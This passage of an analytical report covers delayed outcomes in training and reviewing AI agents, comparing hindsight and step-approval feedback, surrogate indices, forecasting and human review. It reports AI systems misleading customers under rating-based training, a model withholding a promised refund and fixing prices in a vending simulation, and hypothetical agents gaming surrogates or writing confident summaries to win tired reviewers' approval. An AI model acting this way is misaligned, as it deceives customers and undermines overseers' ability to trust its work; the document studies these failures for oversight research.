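Farquhar and colleagues describe RLHS as a remedy for a single-step problem, cite their simulated loan decisions as an example of how hindsight fails, and argue that foresight feedback will be safer for future superhuman systems. Developers would then need other methods for single-step hacking, such as tools that help overseers evaluate difficult work. Farquhar and colleagues assume that deceptive single steps are easier to detect than deceptive plans, and they call this assumption a pragmatic judgement.

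The shopping results pose a problem for this position. A consultation is close to a single step, so MONA with a customer's immediate rating as the approval would be nearly the same as the foresight training that brought utility down to −0.71. Rewarding individual misleading replies was enough to cause that drop, with no long scheme for MONA to prevent.

Those customers gave high ratings because they couldn't see which features the product had, not because they were bad at forecasting. The features already existed, so an overseer with the feature list could have rejected the false claim at once, without simulating anything. This was a detection problem, and access to the facts would have solved it as well as hindsight did. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against ratings from people who know less than the agent, but weaker evidence against ratings from well-informed people who have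 to predict something that hasn't happened yet.

The loan experiment has a similar limit as evidence against hindsight. It deliberately used a wrong outcome measure, which tied the correct answer to nationality, so optimising that measure produced unwanted behaviour. Each paper thus tested its method in conditions that suit it. The RLHS shopping study had misinformed raters and mostly right outcomes, while MONA had faulty outcomes and overseers whose limited judgements the agent couldn't easily exploit in one step. Neither paper compares the two methods on a task where both the ratings and the outcomes are unreliable.

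Hindsight feedback is preferable when an action is largely independent of other actions, when raters depend on the agent for their information, and when the outcome is close to what people want. The study assistant meets these conditions. A pupil may give a complete solution five stars, then fail a quiz the next morning because they can't use the method. Rewarding the quiz result would favour explanations over finished answers. With enough training against the same quiz, however, the assistant might drill pupils on the quiz questions instead of teaching algebra.

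Step approval suits the coding agent better because the agent takes dozens of steps, can alter the tests that grade it, and makes changes that a reviewer can inspect one by one. A simulation would help only if it included an intruder looking for open file stores, whereas a reviewer only needs to object to unexplained permissions. Approval can also be slow and thorough, because training can wait for it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it could even come from prediction markets or entire research projects.

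Neither method is clearly better for the lending agent. Repayment is a good measure of a loan, but it takes months to observe, and only a simulation avoids the wait. A reviewer can judge the file today if they see the original documents and not just the agent's account of them.

The lender could also combine the two approaches by using outcomes to train the reviewers instead of the agent. Reviewers would study last year's defaults, preferably on loans the agent had no part in, and then score the agent's approvals without waiting to see whether borrowers repay. Past outcomes would improve the reviewers' forecasts, but the agent's reward for approving a loan would not depend on how that loan turned out.

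This arrangement would weaken if the reviewers learned from the agent's own files. They might notice that a certain tone goes with a good score and start to approve of the tone. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same danger with a prediction market in the nationality experiment. Traders who spotted the hidden signal would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why the price had risen.

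## Estimating late outcomes early: proxies, past records and simulation

Reviewers who study last year's defaults before scoring today's loan approvals are making a statistical forecast by hand. Economists and medical researchers make such forecasts from data, using an early measurement, called a surrogate, that stands in for a later outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, may measure a tumour's size instead of waiting to see how long the patient lives.

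### The surrogate index

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early measurements into one prediction. They need two sets of data. The experiment records who received a new treatment and what the early measurements were, but the late outcome is still unknown. The historical records contain early measurements and late outcomes, but need not show who was treated. From the historical records, they estimate

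$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\ X = x\,]$$

where $Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ the early measurements and $X$ what was known about each person beforehand. This prediction is the surrogate index. If the experiment assigned people at random, with $W = 1$ for those treated and $W = 0$ for the rest, the estimated long-term effect is

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W = 1\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,\mu(S,X) \mid W = 0\,]$$

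Suppose a lender's old records show that 40% of borrowers who miss their payment on day 30 later default, compared with 2% of those who pay on time. Under the current instructions, 5% miss that payment, so the index predicts a default rate of 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%. The lender tries new instructions on randomly chosen applicants, and missed payments fall to 4%, which lowers the predicted default rate to about 3.5%. The lender can therefore estimate after 30 days, instead of 120, that the new instructions reduce the default rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

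The estimate is correct if three assumptions hold. In the table, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a person's outcomes with and without the treatment, $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ are the same for $S$, and $P$ is the dataset the person belongs to.

| Assumption | In symbols | What would break it for the lender |
|---|---|---|
| **Unconfoundedness:** in the experiment, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it, given $X$ | $W \perp (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) \mid X$ | Staff try the new instructions on the safest applicants |
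| **Surrogacy:** in the experiment, once $S$ and $X$ are known, the treatment carries no further information about the outcome | $W \perp Y \mid S, X$ | The new instructions lead to larger loans, which borrowers can afford for one month but not for four |
| **Comparability:** $S$ and $X$ predict the outcome in the same way in both sets of data | $P \perp Y \mid S, X$ | A recession has begun since the old loans ended |

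Random assignment ensures unconfoundedness. The other two assumptions are harder to satisfy, and the lender can't test them with these data because no borrower has both a recorded treatment and a recorded outcome. If they fail, the error can be large. For example, if the larger loans add two percentage points to the default rate among borrowers with the same payment record, the new instructions raise defaults by about 1.6 points, but the index shows a fall of 0.4 points.

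Athey and colleagues tested the method on a programme whose results were already known. In the late 1980s, Californian counties randomly assigned welfare recipients to a programme that helped them find work, and researchers followed them for nine years. In Riverside, the programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over the nine years by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues hid Riverside's late outcomes and tried to estimate this increase from its early data, using 13,725 people at three other sites as the historical records.

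| Quarters of data used | Early effect taken at face value | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

The early effect overstated the benefit because the benefit faded. The index accounted for this and came close to the actual benefit after a year and a half, but with one quarter of data it was less accurate than the raw figure.

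Restoring the hidden outcomes made it possible to test the assumptions directly. Surrogacy held at six quarters, but comparability did not. Over the nine years, the employment rate of Riverside's participants was about 1.1 percentage points lower than that of people elsewhere with the same background and early record. The estimate was probably still accurate because a gap of this kind lowers the figures for treated and untreated people alike, and so cancels out of the difference between them. The method still relied heavily on its assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, the six quarters of data were compatible with anything from an 18.6-point fall in employment to a 12.4-point rise.

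### Discounts at The Boston Globe

A company can also use the index to decide whom to treat. Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) did this in *Targeting for long-term outcomes* to help The Boston Globe choose which digital subscribers to offer a discount. In August 2018 the newspaper cut the weekly price from \$6.93 to \$4.99 for eight weeks for 806 of about 45,000 subscribers, chosen at random with higher odds for those who seemed likely to cancel.

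The surrogates were each subscriber's revenue over six months and the number of articles they read in each of 20 sections of the website. The researchers used older records to estimate how these related to long-term revenue, then derived a rule for who should get the discount. After 18 months, they compared rules based on three kinds of data, judging each by actual revenue.

| The rule aims to maximise | Result over 18 months |
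|---|---|
| Revenue in the first one to six months | No detectable gain over giving nobody a discount |
| The surrogate index | A significant gain over giving nobody a discount, except when the index used only the first month |
| True 18-month revenue | \$8 more per subscriber than the six-month index (95% confidence interval: \$5 less to \$24 more) |

Early revenue is a poor target here because the discount costs up to \$15.52 in its first eight weeks, while the benefit comes later, from subscribers who would otherwise have left. The index rule and the rule based on true revenue gave the same result for 72% of subscribers. Yang and colleagues estimate the gain from two such experiments at \$4–5 million over three years, but they projected this from the index rather than from observed revenue.

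A surrogate can be less accurate when it is used to choose an action than when it is used to measure the action's effect. Yang and colleagues prove that a rule based on their surrogate index is still the best one if the index gets the sign of the effect right for every kind of subscriber, even if it gets the size wrong.

### What technology companies have found

Few companies can check their surrogates this thoroughly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Their standard problem is to predict, from a week of data, how a change to a ranking algorithm will affect the number of daily users six months later.

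The participants found it hard to beat the simplest surrogate, the short-run value of the same outcome. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. This is compatible with the results from Riverside, because the companies mostly checked whether the early and late decisions agreed. The early effect in Riverside would have passed that test too, since 11.7 and 6.4 both favour the scheme. A lender that has to set aside money for losses needs to know the size of the effect as well as its direction.

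Reversals do happen, especially when companies change prices or the quality of content. Facebook switched off some filters against low-quality posts for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, then recovered within three months and rose above the comparison group's. The Boston Globe's discount was a price change, which may explain why early revenue was a poor proxy there.

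Sigerson and colleagues are wary of surrogates learned from ordinary records instead of experiments. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, various methods based on such records gave biased estimates, some with the wrong sign. They also note that the comparison at The Boston Globe had little statistical power, and that the narrow error margins of a surrogate index don't account for uncertainty about its assumptions. They have the least evidence on harmful changes, because companies tend to stop obviously bad experiments early. This gap matters for agents because a lender most wants to know whether its early measurements would reveal a harmful fault.

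In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) predict late effects directly from past experiments. Drawing on the records of 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, they argue that surrogacy and comparability often fail in practice, partly because a treatment usually continues after the early measurements end. Their method finds the past experiments whose effects developed most like those of the new one over the first 20 days, and uses them to predict its effect on day 55. This requires a large stock of finished experiments, which a lender that waits 120 days for each result and changes models every 60 days would build up slowly.

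### When a better surrogate means a worse outcome

In the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves a surrogate that correlates with better outcomes, yet makes the outcome worse. In the best-known example, people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors in the 1980s prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, but the drugs increased deaths.

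The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether suppressing irregular heartbeats with drugs saved lives. After confirming that the drugs suppressed patients' irregular beats, it randomly assigned the patients to a drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo. The drugs could provoke fatal heart rhythms, and counting irregular beats did not reveal this risk.

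A coding agent can have a similar direct effect. Passing tests is a surrogate for a sound program, but an agent that leaves a file store unsecured raises the risk of theft without changing the test results. Statistical corrections don't solve this problem. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) uses extra measurements to adjust for hidden factors that influence both the surrogate and the outcome. The method is still valid only if the treatment has no direct effect, because the data never record both the treatment and the late outcome for the same person.

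Hidden differences between people can produce the paradox even without a direct effect. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) gives the example of a streaming service. Suppose a new feature makes half the subscribers, who would hardly ever cancel, watch an extra hour a week. The other half, who are close to cancelling, watch ten minutes less, and the share of them who stay falls from 80% to 76%. Average viewing rises by 25 minutes a week, but the service loses an extra 2% of its subscribers.

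For a study assistant, the obvious surrogate for exam results is how well pupils do in practice. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025) tested how AI help affects this surrogate. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. Some pupils practised mathematics with GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third group had no AI help.

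The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that GPT Base raised pupils' practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. When the pupils then had to work without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. Bastani and colleagues found that the safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this loss, and they concluded that pupils had used the unrestricted GPT Base as a "crutch".

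Practice scores normally reflect a pupil's ability, but with GPT Base they partly reflected GPT-4's. They still ranked the two assistants correctly, since GPT Tutor was better both in practice and afterwards, but they were misleading about whether to use GPT Base at all. A short quiz without the assistant would have been a better surrogate and almost as quick.

### Why optimising a surrogate tends to break it

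The doctors and teachers in these cases were trying to improve the real outcome. Training an agent to maximise a surrogate makes the method more likely to fail, because training favours any action that raises the surrogate, including ones that were rare or absent in the historical records.

Suppose the lender rewards its agent for lowering the default rate that the index predicts from payments on day 30. The agent starts offering every borrower a payment-free first month. Nobody can miss a payment on day 30, so the predicted default rate falls from 3.9% to 2%. That is five times the improvement from the new instructions, yet the borrowers are no more likely to repay. An on-time record no longer distinguishes reliable borrowers from others, because everyone has one. Surrogacy fails because the agent changed the early measurement in a way that doesn't improve repayment.

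Selection causes trouble even without such a trick. Say each possible action has a true value $v$, and the index predicts $m = v + e$, where $e$ is an error. If $v$ and $e$ are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances $\sigma_v^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\,v \mid m\,] = \frac{\sigma_v^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_e^2}\; m$$

If the prediction errors and the true values have equal variances, the action with the best prediction achieves on average half of what the index predicts. If the errors have three times the standard deviation of the true values, it achieves a tenth. In both cases, searching among more actions still finds better ones. Searching becomes harmful when the actions that raise the surrogate most also worsen the outcome, as the larger loans would if they helped borrowers through the first month.

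Sigerson and colleagues use the term "metric gaming" for raising a proxy without improving the outcome it is meant to predict. A company might find that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and start sending everyone a notification every seven days, which could raise activity on day 7 but not on day 60. Athey and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which increases clicks on an advertisement but not purchases. They recommend adding a second surrogate, such as time spent on the seller's website. When an agent is being trained, each added measurement rules out one way of raising the proxies without improving the outcome, but the agent can still find others.

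The danger therefore depends on how much room there is to optimise. The first rule at The Boston Globe could only offer a subscriber the discount or withhold it, which left few ways to raise the index without raising revenue. A lender comparing two sets of staff-written instructions is in a similar position. A language-model agent has far more options, and training may adjust it thousands of times.

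Using the index to evaluate the finished agent is safer for the lender than using it in training. Even then, choosing among many agents by their index scores would bring back some of the problem. The lender also needs to keep collecting real outcomes from randomly assigned cases, as The Boston Globe did in its second experiment, so it can notice when the old relationship between the index and those outcomes no longer holds. Sigerson and colleagues conclude that validating a surrogate requires at least some long experiments.

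### Training on questions with known answers

Another way to avoid the wait is to train on cases where it is already over. Forecasting is a natural use for this. Developers take a question that has since been resolved, such as whether a central bank would raise interest rates by June, and give a language model only the information available at an earlier date. The model states a probability $p$, and the developers score it at once against what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, $(p - o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

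$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. The model therefore does best by giving an honest probability. Unlike the customer's rating of a shopping assistant, the score doesn't depend on how convincing the answer sounds.

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, built a system that searched for news from before the forecast date. They trained it on its own forecasts that had beaten the crowd on forecasting websites. On later questions, its average Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the crowd and 0.25 for always answering 50%. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model, with 14 billion parameters, using rewards based on how prediction market questions resolved. It roughly matched the accuracy of o1, a much more expensive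 OpenAI model released in late 2024.

The method works only if the model doesn't already know the answer, which limits how far ahead it can learn to forecast. If a model's knowledge ends on 1 January and training begins on 1 October, it can't be trained on forecasts of more than nine months. Developers can train on longer forecasts by using a model whose knowledge ends earlier, but such models are usually weaker. Search results can also reveal the answer, for instance when a website updates an old article without changing its date.

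Most such questions also concern events that the forecaster can't affect. Old lending cases, like the payment plan records, don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. They are most informative about familiar decisions, such as approving an ordinary loan. No resolved case would have shown what happens when an agent gives every borrower a payment-free month.

### Simulated businesses

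Developers can create the missing cases in a simulation, which can cover months of consequences in little real time. Each simulated outcome in RLHS followed a single purchase, but in a simulated business the effects of hundreds of decisions can build on one another.

Andon Labs released Vending-Bench in 2025. In it, an agent starts with \$500 and runs a simulated vending machine, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Vending-Bench 2 covers one simulated year and scores the agent by the money in its account at the end. Google's Gemini 3 Pro finished with about \$5,500 on average in November 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about \$8,000 in February 2026.

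These are real gains in managing a long task, since an agent that buys the wrong stock in March has less money in June. But Andon Labs also reported that Opus 4.6 earned some of its money by promising a customer a refund and then deciding not to pay it and, in a version with rival machines, by agreeing with competitors to fix prices. In the simulation, keeping a refund of \$3.50 leaves the final balance \$3.50 higher. A real customer might dispute the charge, and a competition authority might take years to bring a case. These consequences affect the score only if the designers include them and they happen before the simulated year ends.

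Simulated customers can make an agent's results look better than they would be in a real shop. In the original Vending-Bench simulation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet turned its \$500 into more than \$1,500 on average. When Anthropic had the same model run a small shop in its office in spring 2025, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked the model into discounts. The simulated customers couldn't haggle, because they bought according to a formula for price and demand. Newer models did better when Anthropic continued the project later that year.

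A simulation for the lending agent would need rules for how borrowers behave. The lender could take these from old records, but it would then be assuming comparability, as it does with the surrogate index. If it also trained the agent in the simulation, the agent could learn to exploit errors in the rules. A simulated year is therefore more useful for rejecting an agent than for approving one. The lender has good reason not to use an agent that grants loans on forged payslips planted by the designers, but an agent that rejects every planted forgery might still miss a kind of fraud the designers hadn't thought of.

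## How delay weakens human review

A lender that doesn't trust its simulation can have a person approve each loan before the agent grants it. Part of this reviewer's work is checking things that are already true or false, such as whether a payslip is genuine. The rest is forecasting, even if the reviewer only ever clicks "approve" or "reject". Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender \$100 and a default costs it \$2,000. If $p$ is the probability of default, approving the loan makes money on average only when

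$$100(1-p) - 2000p > 0, \quad \text{so} \quad p < \frac{100}{2100} \approx 4.8\%$$

On the day of the application, the reviewer has to tell a borrower with a 4% risk from one with a 6% risk. Delay makes this harder because long-range forecasts are often poor and reviewers seldom see the results they need in order to improve. By the time an outcome appears, the reviewer may also have left and the reasons for the approval may be lost.

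### Forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. The forecasters estimated how likely particular countries were to test and declare nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated how likely particular borders were to change. Forecasters counted as experts if they said they had worked on the subject professionally.

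The table gives their average errors as Brier scores, so lower is better. The "base rate" columns give the score for assigning every case a probability equal to the true overall frequency of change, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Years ahead | Nuclear: experts | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: experts | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
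| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Errors grew with the length of the forecast in every column, including the base rate columns, partly because more changes happen in 25 years than in five. Comparing the forecasters' errors with the base rate's allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years but only about an eighth lower at 25. On nuclear weapons, the experts' error was still half the base rate's at 25 years.

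Expertise helped in forecasting which countries would declare nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. For the 25-year period, nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to countries that did go on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. Border experts gave 37% to changes that happened and 14% to those that didn't, slightly worse than the non-experts' 41% and 14%. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that, as the forecast period lengthened, errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for nuclear weapons. Forecast accuracy therefore depends on the subject as well as the delay.

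The study is small, and the nuclear result rests on three countries that changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-changing subjects to give the forecasters a fair chance. The results can't be converted into an accuracy rate for loan approvals, where the forecasts cover months instead of decades but concern the decisions of a new kind of system.

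One of the forecasters' errors applies directly to reviewers. If an event has a constant probability $f$ in each period, the probability that it happens at least once in $T$ periods is

$$1-(1-f)^T$$

Most forecasters who started with a five-year probability of 10% or more raised their later estimates by less than this formula implies. Suppose an engineer approves the coding agent's request to open a file store and thinks there is a 2% chance each week that an intruder will find it. Over the 24 weeks from 3 March to the discovery in August, the chance that an intruder finds it is 38%. An engineer whose estimate stays close to the first week's 2% would greatly underestimate the risk of approving the request.

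A good track record may also be weak evidence that someone can judge the risk of rare disasters. In 1997, the nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5% on average, while the others put it at 13%. The experts scored better because no war occurred, but they would have scored worse if there had been one. Likewise, a reviewer who approves everything an agent proposes can have an excellent record until the first catastrophe.

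### Learning without results

People usually get better at a judgement by finding out when they were wrong. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement and Klein had studied skilled professionals such as fire commanders, but they agreed on two conditions:

- The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning stable relationships between signs that people can identify and what happens later.
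- People must have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal".

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions, and some could recognise an infant with a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Financial analysts and psychotherapists get good feedback on some short-term judgements, but feedback on their long-term failures is, in Kahneman and Klein's words, "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous".

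All three words apply to the loan reviewer. Suppose she approves 50 of the agent's files a day, of which 0.2% are mistakes, and 4% of all borrowers default. In ten working days she approves one bad file. Four months later, about 20 borrowers from those ten days default, and nothing shows which loan she should have refused. Kahneman and Klein use loan approval as an example of a task with weak cues, because defaults are rare.

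Reviewers may not notice that they lack skill, so their confidence is poor evidence that the review is working. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he felt as strongly as before that he understood each candidate.

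Kahneman and Klein went further and called long-term political forecasting "simply impossible", citing Tetlock's earlier work. The nuclear forecasts are evidence against that, because those experts did well over 25 years although they could hardly have had feedback on earlier 25-year forecasts. They may have relied on explicit knowledge of what leads a country to build a bomb, such as an active weapons programme and a perceived threat to its existence. Knowing the causes can apparently make up for some missing feedback, at least where the causes are few and stable.

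Late feedback is hard to use. In *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), participants ran a simulated distribution system in which goods arrived some time after they ordered them. Their costs averaged about ten times those of a benchmark strategy. They tended to forget about goods they had ordered but not yet received, so they ordered again and ended up with far too much stock. *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) concluded that people making investment decisions in a simulated economy also failed to allow for the delay between an action and the response to it.

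A lender's outstanding actions are like undelivered goods. Suppose a lender has 20 defaults a day and wants 15. A manager tightens the approval rules enough to prevent five defaults a day, but she sees no change after a month because the loans now going bad are four months old. She tightens the rules by the same amount again on days 30, 60 and 90. When the first change shows on day 120, the rules are already strict enough to prevent all 20 defaults, and the lender is approving almost nobody.

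Later experiments varied the difficulty of the feedback. Several researchers, including Diehl and Sterman (1995) in *Effects of Feedback Complexity on Dynamic Decision Making*, found that people did worse as delays grew. Practice helped only to a limited extent. In *Boom, Bust, and Failures to Learn in Experimental Markets*, participants repeatedly managed a new product in a simulated market but still fell well short of what was possible, and experience did not reduce the harm that complex feedback did to their results.

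These participants were controlling a system, so the findings apply most directly to the manager who sets an agent's rules. Someone who judges one file at a time has no stock to control, and her main problem is that she gets almost no feedback.

### When the outcome finally arrives

If an engineer lets a coding agent open a file store in March and the company discovers a resulting theft in August, the engineer may have changed jobs by then. The company may also have replaced the model, and the log may contain only the word "approved". Even if somebody traces the theft to that approval, the engineer, who could learn the most from it, may never hear about it.

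A long delay can also make it unclear what counts as the outcome. Decades after writing their questions, Tetlock and colleagues had to decide whether India had in effect been a declared nuclear power before its 1998 tests and whether its border with China had changed. Counting that border as changed raised the average error of the 25-year border forecasts from 0.15 to 0.17. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, notes that a forecast may become impossible to check because nobody reliably measures the relevant quantity any more. A lender that redefines "default" halfway through a loan creates the same difficulty.

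Reviewers learn much less from an outcome when they don't know the reasons for a judgement. Tetlock and colleagues imagine a forecaster in 1997 who gives North Korea's regime a 20% chance of surviving ten years and, if it survives, a 90% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons. Another forecaster gives it a 90% chance of surviving and a 20% chance of then acquiring them. Both therefore put the chance that the regime survives and acquires nuclear weapons at 18%. A record of those two answers would show no disagreement, and nobody could tell from the later nuclear test which forecaster had understood the country better.

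The same goes for the file store. An engineer might approve the request because she believes the store holds only test data, or because she believes the permission will expire overnight. The theft shows that the approval was a mistake, but the company can correct the belief behind it only if it knows which belief that was. These cases show how that knowledge gets lost, but not how often this happens in companies that run agents.

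### People supervising AI agents

Most current evidence about supervising agents concerns attention and trust. Mitchell and colleagues describe research in which experienced software developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies they cite, users took a fluent style or citations as a sign of accuracy. In some of the real conversations with Anthropic's Claude examined in another analysis, users' beliefs or actions drifted away from reality while the users rated the conversations favourably.

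Checks like these are particularly weak when harm comes late. The coding agent's tests pass within a minute whether or not the file store is open. But the research doesn't compare quick outcomes with slow ones, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from delay rather than from tedium and the volume of material to read.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that supervising AI gradually erodes the skills that supervision requires. Their evidence for this is more indirect and includes research on older kinds of automation, developers' own accounts of losing concentration, and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. They call some of this evidence initial, and writing essays is very different from approving an agent's actions.

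Their most serious concern is a feedback loop between review and training. Developers may treat approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate an agent. Tired reviewers approve more quickly and accept explanations that merely read well. Even if no developer intends it, training then favours confident summaries and simplified plans. These are easier to approve without thought, so the next round of review is weaker still.

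Invented approval rates for the lending agent show how the incentive could shift.

| | Sound file | Bad file with a plain summary | Bad file with a confident summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert reviewer approves** | 95% | 20% | 25% |
| **Tired reviewer approves** | 98% | 80% | 95% |

When the reviewer is alert, an agent that produces bad loan files can raise its approval rate by 75 percentage points if it learns to produce sound ones, but by only five if it learns to write more confidently. When the reviewer is tired, the agent gains 18 points from sound files and 15 from confident writing. Training on the tired reviewer's approvals would therefore reward confident writing almost as much as good lending.

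Delay allows careless approvals to continue for longer. If borrowers defaulted overnight, the losses would soon expose those approvals. If defaults took 120 days to appear and developers trained a new model every 60 days, they could train two more models on the careless approvals before the first defaults came in.

The case for the whole loop rests on argument, and Mitchell and colleagues present it as a potential failure. Liang and colleagues measured one part of it in their shopping experiment, where training on immediate ratings made assistants mislead customers more. But the raters were mostly simulated, and their judgement didn't decline from one round to the next. Testing the whole loop would require following the same reviewers and agent through several rounds of training, with an independent check on how many bad actions the reviewers let through.

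### What could make review better

A company could send reviewers the outcomes of their past approvals. This would supply some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary, but such feedback has not always helped. Kahneman stayed confident in his assessments of officer candidates even after statistics showed that they predicted performance poorly. *The effects of feedback format on dynamic decision making* (2002) compared two ways of presenting feedback and found that, with both, participants knew what made their task complex but couldn't cope with the complexity. Feedback seems most likely to help when outcomes are frequent and clear. Weather forecasters, for example, do better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail.

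Reviewers can practise on old cases instead of waiting for their own results. The lender could show them last year's files without the outcomes, and reveal each outcome as soon as they had given a probability. Researchers did something similar with the neonatal nurses. They interviewed the nurses about specific cases and identified the signs the nurses were using, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. They then turned these signs into a training programme for new nurses. Hospitals adopted it widely, though Kahneman and Klein give no figures on how much its trainees improved.

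For loans, they would go further and replace the officer's judgement with a statistical formula. They cite an analysis of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, in which formulas predicted better than people in 63 studies, about equally well in 65 and worse in eight. Much of the advantage comes from the formulas' consistency, since people often judge the same file differently on different days. A formula needs many similar cases, a measurable outcome and conditions that don't change too quickly. The lender has these for ordinary loans. The company that runs the coding agent probably lacks them for thefts, and neither company has them for a fault that appeared with last week's model.

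Reviewing a decision again should help when new information has arrived since the first review. A reviewer who returns to a loan file on day 31 knows whether the borrower made the payment due on day 30, which makes the rest of the loan much easier to forecast than it was on the day of the application. A second look at an unchanged file adds little, unless the second reviewer brings fresh attention or different knowledge. Mitchell and colleagues propose audits in which reviewers re-examine past decisions, but they don't estimate how many errors these would catch.

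Direct evidence supports combining several people's judgements. Tetlock and colleagues found that averages of enough forecasts beat both the typical forecaster and the base rate at all three forecasting horizons, with the largest benefit at 25 years. Averaging reduces random error but doesn't correct a mistake that everyone shares, such as trusting a convincing forged payslip. Using several reviewers also costs several times as much as using one, so a company would have to reserve it for a small share of actions.

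Some techniques try to improve the forecast by changing the question. In Klein's "premortem", a team imagines that its plan has already failed and spends two minutes writing down why. An engineer about to approve the open permission would imagine that it is August and someone has stolen the files. According to Kahneman and Klein, people come up with more criticisms when they treat an outcome as certain. But finding more criticisms isn't the same as judging the outcome's probability more accurately, and a team practiced at imagining disasters could start refusing harmless requests.

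Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors among an agent's outputs to see whether reviewers notice them. A lender could include a forged payslip and tell the reviewer the same afternoon whether she caught it. This gives her fast, unambiguous feedback on her attention, but only for faults someone already knows how to plant.

Reviewers can judge some slow effects without a difficult forecast. Tetlock and colleagues point out that structural engineers can't say exactly when a house will slide down a hill, but can estimate how the risk depends on the slope, the soil and the depth of the foundations. Similarly, a security engineer doesn't need to predict the date of a theft to know that a file store open to outsiders is dangerous. A teacher who has read about the Turkish trial has good reason to object when a study assistant hands out full solutions, long before the summer exam.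 In such cases others have already seen the outcome, so the reviewer only needs to recognise the hazard and have the authority to refuse.

Engineers can rely on knowledge from earlier projects because soil and concrete still behave in much the same way. But an agent's behaviour can change with each new model or set of instructions, and when it does, the reviewer must again predict the consequences of its actions without feedback.

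## Errors that lie dormant: latent conditions and active failures

A file store that a coding agent leaves open is a hazard immediately, but it causes no loss until an intruder finds it. In *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (1990), the psychologist James Reason called this kind of error a latent failure. He defined it as a decision or action whose damage may lie dormant for a long time, until it combines with a local trigger such as someone else's mistake, a technical fault or unusual conditions. It is present well before anyone could recognise that an accident has begun. An active failure, by contrast, is an error or violation with an immediate adverse effect.

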